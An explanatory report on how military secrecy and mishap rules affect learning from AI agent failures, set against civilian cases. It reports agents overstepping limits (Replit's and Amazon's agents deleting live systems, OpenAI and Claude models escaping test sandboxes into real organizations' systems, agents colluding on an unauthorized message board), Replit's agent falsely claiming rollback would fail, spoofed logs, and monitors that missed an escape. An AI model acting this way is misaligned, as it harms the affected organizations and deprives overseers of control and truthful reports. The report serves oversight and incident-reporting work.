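# How Classification and Secrecy Affect Learning from Military AI Agent Failures

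## AI agents, military secrecy and learning from failure

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks by using tools such as file systems, databases or other software. Many companies run agents. Since December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the War Department, has offered its workforce the same families of commercial models through a portal, GenAI.mil, where staff can build their own agents. The models make the same kinds of mistakes in both places. A company's mistake often becomes public through a customer's complaint, a news story or the developer's own account, so people outside the company can learn from it. A report of a mistake in a military headquarters goes through supervisors, safety offices and sometimes classified channels, and may stop at any point. The question is how often secrecy stops it and what benefit the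 secrecy brings.

### What agents do, and how they go wrong

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, the model generates a step, such as opening a file or querying a database, and ordinary software executes it. The result goes back to the model, which generates the next step, and this repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. An early error therefore affects every later step, and some steps are hard to reverse.

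Most failures are mundane. An agent may misread an instruction and overwrite records it had permission to edit, or treat a sentence hidden in a document as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection. It may also hallucinate, stating something false with confidence and then building on it. Hallucination is familiar enough that the War Department named it in the release that launched GenAI.mil and presented a link to Google Search as a way to reduce it.

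Hallucinations are also easier for outsiders to find when a document is public. The accounting firm KPMG withdrew a published report on AI in business after GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found false claims in its case studies, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. The Pentagon also uses generative AI to draft documents. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) recounted how Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress, which he judged the team's best in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and it is unclear how the department verifies such drafts before sending them. The report may well be excellent, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing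 its title.

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a *near miss* is one in which it could have. Near misses are worth recording because they expose the same faults before they cause harm, but official definitions differ on whether to count them. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. A reporting program that the House Armed Services Committee (2026) drafted in May would count both, because its "covered AI incident" includes an event that, under reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have led to significant harm. Most of the events listed in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, involve theft, sabotage or spying. The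 bill also covers deceptive behavior and "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model, if the department did not already know of the behavior. If an agent nearly shipped the wrong parts to a squadron, the event could qualify under the House text and fall outside the Senate bill.

### From failure to correction

Take an invented case. A supply office uses an agent to reconcile its spare-parts records. The agent treats two similar part numbers as one, overwrites the stock entries and marks the job complete. Several things have to happen before anyone can say that the military has learned from it:

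1. Someone notices. A technician who finds an empty shelf three weeks later may blame a clerk.
2. Someone reports it, with the instruction, the model version and the log of the agent's actions. "The AI messed up the inventory" is not much use to anybody.
3. Someone investigates. The fault could lie in the model, in the wording of the instruction, in the permissions that the office gave the agent, or in a database that was already wrong.
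4. The investigators share the finding with other offices that run the same model, and with the developer, the company that trained it.
5. Someone changes the system. The developer can retrain the model. The office can require a person's approval before the agent overwrites anything.
6. Someone checks the change, by running the original task again to see whether the error comes back.

The House draft sets out much the same steps, from prompt reporting through trend analysis to a written corrective plan. The last step is the weakest because, for the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm that the planned measures are in place before the system stays in operation, but not that they work. Retesting is only one of the responses officials may choose.

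This path can fail even without secrecy. The supply office might just remove the agent's permission to edit records. That would fix the problem there, but every other office with the same setup would still have the fault, and the developer would never hear of it. People may also miss the error. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that the Pentagon's next step must include training users against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines. Leaders' enthusiasm for the tool may be another obstacle. Glassman said of the workforce that "they're pressurized to use it", and staff under that pressure could be slow to complain about GenAI.mil, although this is a guess.

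### Four kinds of secrecy

**Classification** is the legal marking of information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, which restricts access to cleared people who need it. The rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in 2026. An official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into one of eight categories. Two of those categories closely fit agent failures. One covers military plans, weapons systems or operations, and the other covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Classifying these failures does offer real protection, because if a planted sentence can redirect a military agent, an adversary can learn what to plant from a published account of the failure.

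Officials may not classify information to conceal an administrative error or to spare an agency embarrassment, so the supply office cannot lawfully mark its mix-up Secret because it looks bad. But markings can spread even when nobody wants to hide anything. A person who summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the new document, so an account of the mix-up that quotes a Secret deployment order becomes Secret as well. Under the executive order, writers should put a small classified portion into an addendum "whenever practicable" and leave the rest open. This partly solves the problem, because some failures can be understood without the classified context, such as an agent merging two similar part numbers. An error in ranking targets might be hard to understand without it.

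Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not. A list of every agent failure in the department would be what a safety researcher most wants, but it could also show an adversary where the department relies on agents and where they are weak. If officials cannot settle on an earlier date for declassification, the default period is ten years, which they can extend to 25. The same House committee wants new models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, so an account released after ten years will almost certainly describe a model that is no longer in use.

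Compartments restrict access further, so even people with a Top Secret clearance can see only the programs they have been admitted to. All classified information is also subject to the need-to-know rule. Whoever holds the information must confirm the other person's clearance and need before passing it on, according to an official briefing booklet copied on the website The Black Vault. This rule makes it hard to warn others about a fault in a shared model, because the holder has to know who needs the warning, and the office most exposed to the fault may be in a program the holder has never heard of.

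**Controlled unclassified information** (CUI) covers all unclassified information that requires safeguarding or limits on dissemination, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises both the CUI and classification systems. ISOO (2026) repeated this definition in a September notice to agencies. Staff need no clearance to see CUI and can pass it to colleagues who need it for government work, but they may not post it publicly. If an agent deletes a folder, a supply clerk may not post a screenshot that shows controlled stock data on a forum, though a company employee might post a similar one if the employer allows it. In March ISOO (2026) also reminded agencies that personnel may not enter classified information or CUI into AI systems that connect to the internet or to other environments that lack the necessary approval. The clerk therefore cannot paste the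 records into the public version of the model to see whether the error recurs.

**Safety privilege** is the legal protection that keeps a military safety board's confidential testimony and analysis from being used in court or released to the public. It applies whether or not the subject is sensitive. It encourages candor by letting witnesses admit mistakes without supplying evidence for a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing.

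**Commercial confidentiality** lets companies withhold information, possibly even from the Pentagon. Developers guard their training methods and internal test results, contractors guard their products, and contracts can bind both to secrecy. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October would require AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other worrying behavior (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Banks said that it would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs", which suggests that the department does not reliably receive such information now.

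### Keeping the public out, and keeping insiders apart

Secrecy toward the public and barriers between insiders cause different harms. A failure kept from the public can still be fully fixed if an account of it reaches the people who run the platform and the people who trained the model. But independent researchers cannot test the official explanation, a civilian hospital or bank that uses the same model gets no warning, and voters cannot judge whether the department is being careful.

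Secrecy between insiders prevents repairs. If the log of the parts mix-up is Secret and the developer's engineers cannot access the network that holds it, the fault stays in the model even if everyone wants it fixed. The same happens when people in one compartment learn of a fault and people in another do not.

How secrecy affects learning depends on the kind of secrecy. Safety privilege withholds testimony from the public so that witnesses will tell investigators more, and it may on balance increase what the military learns. CUI rules mostly keep information from outsiders. Compartments restrict sharing among insiders, so they probably harm learning the most. Ordinary classification still lets Secret information reach many cleared people, but only if someone sends it to them. Commercial confidentiality can keep information from both the public and the customer.

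### How far US military use had gone

About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of President Trump's second term, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. In September 2026, Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used it nearly every day, as reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its headline to a top defense official. The two figures conflict, but the officials may have counted different things. By either count, more than half the workforce had tried the portal within ten months.

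The count of agents is less precise. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks, and on May 1 the War Department wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Neither Glassman nor the department distinguished agents that can alter files or databases from those that only follow a saved set of instructions. Some uses are modest. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August, a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave filling out travel forms as an example of what staff could automate.

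All of this runs at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's authorization for cloud systems that hold CUI, so classification is not the main obstacle to telling others about a failure for most of the military agents that the public knows about. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported users' mixed reactions to the portal a little over a week after the launch, and one user later published a review in DefenseScoop that credited the development team with acting on feedback. These users gave opinions of a product, but none explained what an agent had broken.

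Classified use is newer and much harder to measure. The May 1 release announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. It was unclear at the time whether all eight companies already had authorization, and Pentagon spokespersons did not answer DefenseScoop's questions. Anthropic's models had reached classified networks earlier through a partnership with the software company Palantir, but the department later blacklisted Anthropic over a dispute about limits on military use. In September Mazol still described deployment as a future step, saying the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models to its secret and top secret networks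 and into compartmented special access programs.

Almost nothing is public about how agents have failed on any of these networks. The military AI failures reported in the press involve other kinds of systems. A news article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026) described 30 drone boats that stalled in a 2025 Navy test after their systems rejected their inputs, and a counterdrone test in Oregon that started a 22-acre fire. As far as the article shows, neither case involved a language-model agent. The manufacturer, Anduril, played both down as "alleged setbacks". The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on battlefield AI, *Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI Amid Calls for Safeguards* (2026), but it concerns harm that might happen.

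Half a million people use the tools almost daily, and judging from how the same models behave elsewhere, ordinary failures must have occurred. Some accounts of those failures may be in classified files. Others may never have been written, because the department had no central place to send them. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley described the House plan for a reporting program as the first of its kind for the department.

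## How civilian agent failures become known and get fixed

Civilian agent failures have no central reporting channel either. Some become public because a customer complains online, others because a developer publishes an account or an employee talks to a newspaper. Databases then collect these public reports, and since October 2026 outside evaluators have been working inside some of the leading AI companies. These sources provide different information. A customer can describe the damage, but the explanation is usually in logs that only the developer or operator has.

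### Complaints from users

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, despite his order to freeze changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin wrote about the deletion on X on July 18 and shared screenshots of the agent's replies, some of which SFist (2025) quoted. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that staff had worked through the weekend and begun to separate live databases from the ones developers experiment on. He also offered a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV.

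Lemkin got an answer from the chief executive within two days, which few customers do. He had founded a community for software businesses, and a deleted database is easy to explain in a short post. A customer with no following who lost a folder of notes might have received only a form letter from customer support, and nobody else would have heard about the loss.

Users can also misjudge what happened. According to the agent's reply to Lemkin, a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had trusted the reply, the public record would now describe a permanent loss. Journalists often quoted the claim in the agent's apology that it had "panicked", but the apology explains little, because a language model can generate a plausible story about its own behavior whether or not the story matches the cause.

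### Accounts from developers

A developer's postmortem can reveal much more, and Anthropic published some of the most detailed ones in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later.

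Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew about it. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, started notifying the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

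Only people with access to the test records could have found these incidents. No customer could have posted about them, and the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest of the three incidents had been in the records since April.

Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

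The September account also corrected the July diagnosis, showing that an early postmortem can be wrong even when a developer has all the logs and wants to publish. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were simulated. Researchers later re-ran the models from midway through the incidents with altered evidence. When they gave Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuit of their task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude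 believed based on Claude's own statements.

Developers choose what to release. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 case and, in July, held back the others to protect the organizations involved. Disclosure may also be easier after another developer has gone first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, presented the news as the second such admission by a major laboratory that month, and Anthropic could point out that its models had not needed to exploit a new flaw as OpenAI's had. In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, could give its own account. It reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group concerned with OpenAI's obligations as a nonprofit.

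### Leaks to the press

Amazon's experience with its coding agent, Kiro, is closer to what one would expect in a military office. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem. The public learned of the outage about two months later, when the newspaper published its story, which The Decoder summarized. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

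Amazon disputed nearly all of this. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had asked about it and denied that a second event had affected AWS. GeekWire called the public rebuttal unusual, and The Standard carried a similar statement that an AWS spokesperson gave to Reuters.

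The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Someone gave the agent more access than it should have had, and the agent used that access to delete something important. Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted it. "User error" and "AI error" therefore describe two parts of the same event, and an engineer at another company would want to know about both.

Amazon said it had already learned from the outage without any publicity. It reviewed the event and added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems. But because of Amazon's silence, for two months other companies that gave coding agents similar access could not learn from its mistake, and nobody outside the company could judge whether the new safeguards were adequate.

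Even inaccurate press reports can lead companies to disclose useful details about a failure. In March 2026 the Financial Times linked several outages of Amazon's shopping site to AI-written code, and later corrected some of its claims. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, treated Amazon's two rebuttals as a sign that its communications had shifted from informing to coping. Amazon published the detail about the wiki only to correct the newspaper, but it is useful to any company whose agents read internal documents.

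The table sets these cases side by side, with Anthropic's fourth incident on its own row because it surfaced later.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it | When a fix followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database | July 2025 | July 18, 2025 | The customer, on X | Rollout began by July 20, 2025 |
| Amazon's Kiro deletes part of a live system | Mid-December 2025 | About February 20, 2026 | Employees, through the Financial Times | Before Amazon's public reply in February |
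| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems | Over a weekend before the disclosure | July 21, 2026 | OpenAI | Partial fixes came before OpenAI resumed training and testing, according to Not For Private Gain |
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Tests stopped July 23; new controls by August 31 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic | The controls announced in August also apply |

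The delay before the public found out ranged from about a day to eight months. It was shortest when the person harmed was a customer with an audience, and longest when no victim had noticed the failure. The table can include only failures that eventually became public, so it doesn't show how many companies have had an incident like Kiro's that no employee disclosed to a reporter.

### Incident databases and their gaps

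The AI Incident Database, which the researcher Sean McGregor introduced in 2021, groups published reports about the same event into a single record. The OECD's monitor similarly groups news articles, and uses AI to summarize events and classify them as incidents or hazards. Both make old cases easier to find, but they can include only cases that someone else has already published. In January 2026, for example, neither could have listed the Kiro outage unless an employee had already disclosed it.

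The summaries can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss when explaining its label, although Lemkin had recovered the data. A reader who relied on the entry would overestimate the damage and miss the case's most practical lesson, which is to try the rollback even when the agent claims it will fail.

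Counting failures is even harder. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* combines drone crashes, the stalled Navy boats, the fire in Oregon and failures in Ukraine in one entry. It draws on about 30 articles from a single week, many of which retell the same story. The monitor labeled an article a hazard when it appeared on Yahoo! Finance and an incident when U.S. News & World Report carried it under the same headline. The entry classifies the event by industry, type of harm and severity, but has no field for whether anyone fixed the problem.

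As a result, the record reflects what interests journalists. Drone crashes at a famous weapons company get dozens of articles in several languages, while an agent that merges two part numbers in a warehouse gets none. The databases are good for finding examples but poor for estimating how often agents fail or whether that rate has changed. An increase in recorded failures may mean that agents fail more often, that more agents are in use, or that more reporters cover the subject.

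### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can see what a company has not published. Earlier outside testing was more limited. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Such tests also tended to come late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organization Apollo Research, argued that testing only the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

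METR's investigation of that incident illustrates what closer access can add, since nobody could have worked out its findings from Hugging Face's side alone. METR staff spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

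Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Governments make much the same arrangement with cleared inspectors.

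METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the first results of this arrangement, covered how much AI speeds up research rather than failures. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, but they know roughly how much is missing, which they would not know from a fully secret review.

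OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors and set rules for settling disputes and for disclosure periods before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with an agreed right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week visit to review the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the program looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

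Even with generous access, these evaluators would miss most everyday failures, because they study models in development and the company's own safeguards, not how customers use the agents. They would learn that an agent had deleted a client's database only if the developer already knew about it and thought it worth showing them.

### Why better reporting is hard

A standard reporting system might help fill the gaps in these channels. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) considered what such a system would need for agents. Two lead authors combined the views of 23 co-authors, who are experts from universities and industry. The study covers attacks on agents rather than ordinary mistakes, and it collects expert judgment rather than data on how often reporting fails, but several of its concerns apply more widely.

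The evidence about a failure may be false. An attacker who knows what a report will include can design an attack that leaves no trace in it, and a compromised agent may alter its own logs. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined in the Hugging Face investigation were spoofed, according to noze. Even an investigator who obtains the log may therefore reach the wrong conclusion by relying on it alone.

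Incident reports can also leak secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system because its operator must report incidents, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. Publishing only totals does not fully remove the risk, since someone could submit a batch of fake reports, subtract them from the published totals and infer what a competitor had reported. These are civilian versions of the argument for classification, and they suggest that some secrecy around incident reports would be sensible even if the military were not involved.

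Companies that fear leaks may report less. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation as evidence that reporting can be mandatory and still protect the people who report. Airlines and crews there have both mandatory and voluntary schemes. The rules require identifying details to be removed, and reporters are not supposed to be punished for honest mistakes. For agents, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend standard reports that avoid narrative and use categories too broad to identify a single company.

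That would protect companies, but it would lose much of what made Anthropic's account useful. Another laboratory that read only the category "misconfigured test environment" would not know to look for exercises whose instructions rule out internet access while the network allows it. Pustozerova and colleagues partly address this by proposing different levels of detail for the public, for people who need to reproduce the failure and for courts. The people reproducing the failure would need the full story, and deciding who they are is the same need-to-know problem that the military has.

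According to the paper, people involved in an incident may hold different versions of what happened, with no single agreed truth. Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times fits that description well. An incident form that allowed only one cause would have let Amazon enter "access controls" and leave out the agent.

Legal duties leave gaps too. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but not weaknesses that an attacker could have used, unless they lead to harm. The act also requires logs from these systems to be kept for at least six months. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, by which time a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

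### Whether the fixes lasted

Replit's fix addressed the specific danger, because an agent that cannot reach the live database while developing software cannot delete it by mistake. Lemkin called the changes "good, important steps" but said that such tools were still not ready for many commercial uses. His comments are a customer's impression from the week of the accident, so they do not show how well the separation worked afterward.

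Publicity did less to improve other companies' products. A few days after Lemkin's posts, Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, described how Google's Gemini coding agent had deleted the files of a user named Anurag Gupta. That was too soon for Google to have learned much from Replit. Amazon had five months, and its engineers could hardly have missed the Replit story, which the technology press covered widely, but they still let an agent with too much access alter a live system. Both companies then restricted access to live systems, each after an accident of its own. Publicity probably makes it easier for other companies to learn, but someone in each company still has to check whether the same thing could happen there, and it is easy to assume that it could not.

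The break-ins during testing are a better argument for disclosure, because somebody did check. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records within two days, and the search uncovered incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. Once several companies had published, outsiders could compare the incidents. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that they were becoming "something of a pattern" (Willison 2026). The technology site The Next Web had reported breaches at three laboratories that shared one testing vendor. Its article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the problem lay in the supply chain for tests rather than in four separate model failures. A laboratory that knew only about its own incident would have had trouble reaching that conclusion.

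The supply-chain explanation covers only part of the problem. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented these actions.

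Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes repairs beyond the connection itself. A new monitor blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, and outside testers must follow a set of rules. They now have to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model what it may not do instead of merely saying that it has no internet access. Anthropic also admitted that its earlier monitoring had largely overlooked tests run by outside firms. In a related effort to remove training tasks that reward cheating, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

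Anthropic then tested some of these repairs by recreating parts of the incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That rate is an improvement but still high, and models may behave differently in a simulation. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior. Anthropic also ran the Mythos 5 incident against another set of monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, and found that they would have missed it because they relied on the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Replit and Amazon announced safeguards after their accidents, but neither is publicly known to have tested them against the original failures.

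## How the military counts and investigates accidents, and where agent errors fit

Replit, Amazon and Anthropic each decided for themselves how to investigate their failures. The armed services have fixed procedures for accidents, with trained investigators and an office that must respond to each recommendation. But they developed these procedures for crashed aircraft, exploding ammunition and injured people, and the procedures apply to an agent error only if it counts as an accident. Most agent errors probably don't count, for reasons that have little to do with secrecy.

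### What counts as a mishap

The Department of Defense calls an accident a *mishap*. Its instruction *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last amended in 2019) defines a mishap as an unplanned event or series of events that damages the department's property, injures its personnel, or makes them ill through their work. Harm to outsiders or their property also counts if the department's activities caused it.

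To apply the definition, safety staff ask whether the event resulted in death, injury, illness or property damage and, if it did, whether that outcome was intended. If the harm was unintended, the event is a mishap. If there was no harm, the department-wide procedure ends, and staff need only consider treating the event as a near miss under their own service's guidance.

Each mishap then gets a class, which largely determines how many people investigate it and how senior they are. The instruction still lists older dollar thresholds, such as $2 million for Class A. The table gives the Air Force's current, higher thresholds, taken from the Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap investigation process*.

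| Class | Cost | Other events that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more | A death or permanent total disability; a destroyed aircraft; a space vehicle's permanent loss of its primary mission capability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million | A permanent partial disability; three or more people admitted to a hospital; lesser permanent losses of a space vehicle's capability |
| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | An injury or work illness that costs someone at least a day of work or forces a permanent change of job |
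| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | A recordable injury or illness that fits no higher class |
| E | Under $25,000 | None; covers minor events that are still worth reporting to prevent mishaps |

The entry for space vehicles is unusual because it counts lost function. If a satellite permanently loses the ability to do its main job, the loss is a Class A mishap even if no one identifies a broken part. The Air Force could write a similar rule for planning systems ruined by an agent, but the published mishap classes don't include one.

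The Air Force also recognizes *hazards*, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap but have not yet hurt anyone or damaged anything. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) requires all personnel to report the hazards they identify, and supervisors to remove them or reduce them to an acceptable level. As written, this duty is broad enough to cover an agent with too much access. But the Air Force sorts hazard reports into aviation, ground, space and weapons, so a clerk reporting a misbehaving agent would have to decide that the problem was a "ground" hazard.

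The department's instruction also exempts 21 kinds of events. Many of these exemptions are about injuries, including those that people suffer while dressing or sneezing. A few could matter for agents:

- damage done directly by an enemy
- damage from sabotage, terrorism or other crimes
- intentional or expected damage during authorized testing or combat training
- mishaps involving contractors' employees whom the department does not directly supervise

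When a unit claims an exemption, a Department of the Air Force manual on ground safety requires investigators to upload documents that support the claim. In Class A and B mishaps, the Air Force Safety Center reviews the documents.

The Air Force adds an exemption for drones. If a commander deliberately accepts the risk of losing one because the mission is worth it, the loss is not a reportable mishap. The command's safety office emails the Air Force's chief of safety the date, the location if known, a short narrative and the name of whoever accepted the risk. If an agent crashed a drone on such a mission, that email might be the safety office's only record of the agent.

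### Three agent errors

Suppose a planner at an air base asks an agent to delete old files, and the agent deletes the database that holds the wing's flight schedules. Whether this is a mishap depends on whether data counts as property. The department defines property damage as damage to facilities, equipment, property or materiel, and does not mention data. If the help desk restores a backup within a few hours, the definition will make no practical difference.

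If there is no backup, staff might spend 800 hours rebuilding the database at $80 an hour, or $64,000. The department counts hours of repair work toward the cost of a mishap, so a safety officer who regarded data as property could call the deletion a Class C ground mishap, in the same subcategory as accidents during clerical work. The wing commander would then have to order a safety investigation. It seems more likely that a safety officer would call the deletion an IT problem. Air Force units may report events even when the rules don't require it, but a busy office has little reason to do so.

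How the deletion is investigated also depends on its cause. If the agent obeyed an instruction that someone had hidden in one of the old files, the deletion was probably sabotage, which is exempt from the mishap rules. Cyber staff and perhaps criminal investigators would then handle it. But an ordinary misreading by the agent can leave the same empty database, so the office may have to choose a channel before it knows the cause. Air Force commanders must open an investigation to determine whether an exemption applies, which would help here, but only after someone had recognized the deletion as damage.

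In the second case, an agent summarizes intelligence reports and states that a militia has left a village. An analyst checks the original reports, sees that the militia is still there and corrects the summary. Nothing was damaged, so this is not a mishap. The error could still be a near miss, which the Department of Defense defines as an undesired event that would have caused harm, damage or an undesired loss of resources under slightly different circumstances. A patrol sent into the village because of the summary would have been in danger.

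The analyst could also report a hazard, but the Air Force does not allow investigators to promise confidentiality in hazard investigations. If she admitted approving earlier summaries without checking them, her supervisor could use the admission against her. She would also have to keep the classified parts of her report out of the Air Force's ordinary safety database. She would probably fix the sentence and tell nobody outside her office.

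The third agent confuses two buildings and nominates the wrong one as a target. Officers approve the nomination, and an aircraft bombs the building. How the military handles the error depends on who was inside.

If American or allied troops were inside, the strike is friendly fire, which requires both a safety investigation and a legal one, even if the only loss is equipment. The combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for operations in the region, must convene the legal investigation and must endorse the safety report before it goes to the service's safety center. If investigators find something troops need to know urgently, they can send a warning before the report is finished, but the commander must endorse the warning first.

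If local civilians were inside, no such requirement applies. The department's definition of friendly fire covers American and friendly forces, officials and contractors, and aid workers who accompany or operate with US forces, but not local residents. The general definition of a mishap includes injuries to outsiders, so read literally, it could cover the strike. But the crew meant to destroy the building they hit, which makes it hard to say whether the outcome was intended. The case would probably go to an inquiry into civilian harm, which is run under separate rules. That inquiry would have to establish who died and whether the officers had acted properly, and might never examine why the agent confused the buildings. Whether the error gets a technical investigation could therefore depend on whether it killed soldiers or villagers.

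Of the three errors, only the strike on friendly troops is certain to produce a safety investigation. The other two may be better suited to an Air Force *safety study*, in which investigators combine two or more similar events to look for a common cause. One of the Air Force's examples is radar outages at different sites that are not otherwise reportable. Ten deleted databases at ten bases would make a good subject for a study, but studies are voluntary, and someone would first have to know about all ten deletions.

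### How a safety investigation proceeds

An agent's error can also reach a safety board by causing a physical accident. Suppose the deleted database had also held inspection dates, and without them a fighter jet took off with a part overdue for inspection and crashed. The crash would be a Class A mishap because it destroyed an aircraft, regardless of how the board treats data loss.

The commander of the nearest regular Air Force base immediately appoints an interim board, which usually works for only a day or two. The board collects evidence that could deteriorate, including witnesses' memories. In this case it would also need to save the agent's log, the planner's instruction and the exact version of the model. Officers trained to preserve wreckage might not think to save the model version, particularly if nobody yet suspects an agent was involved.

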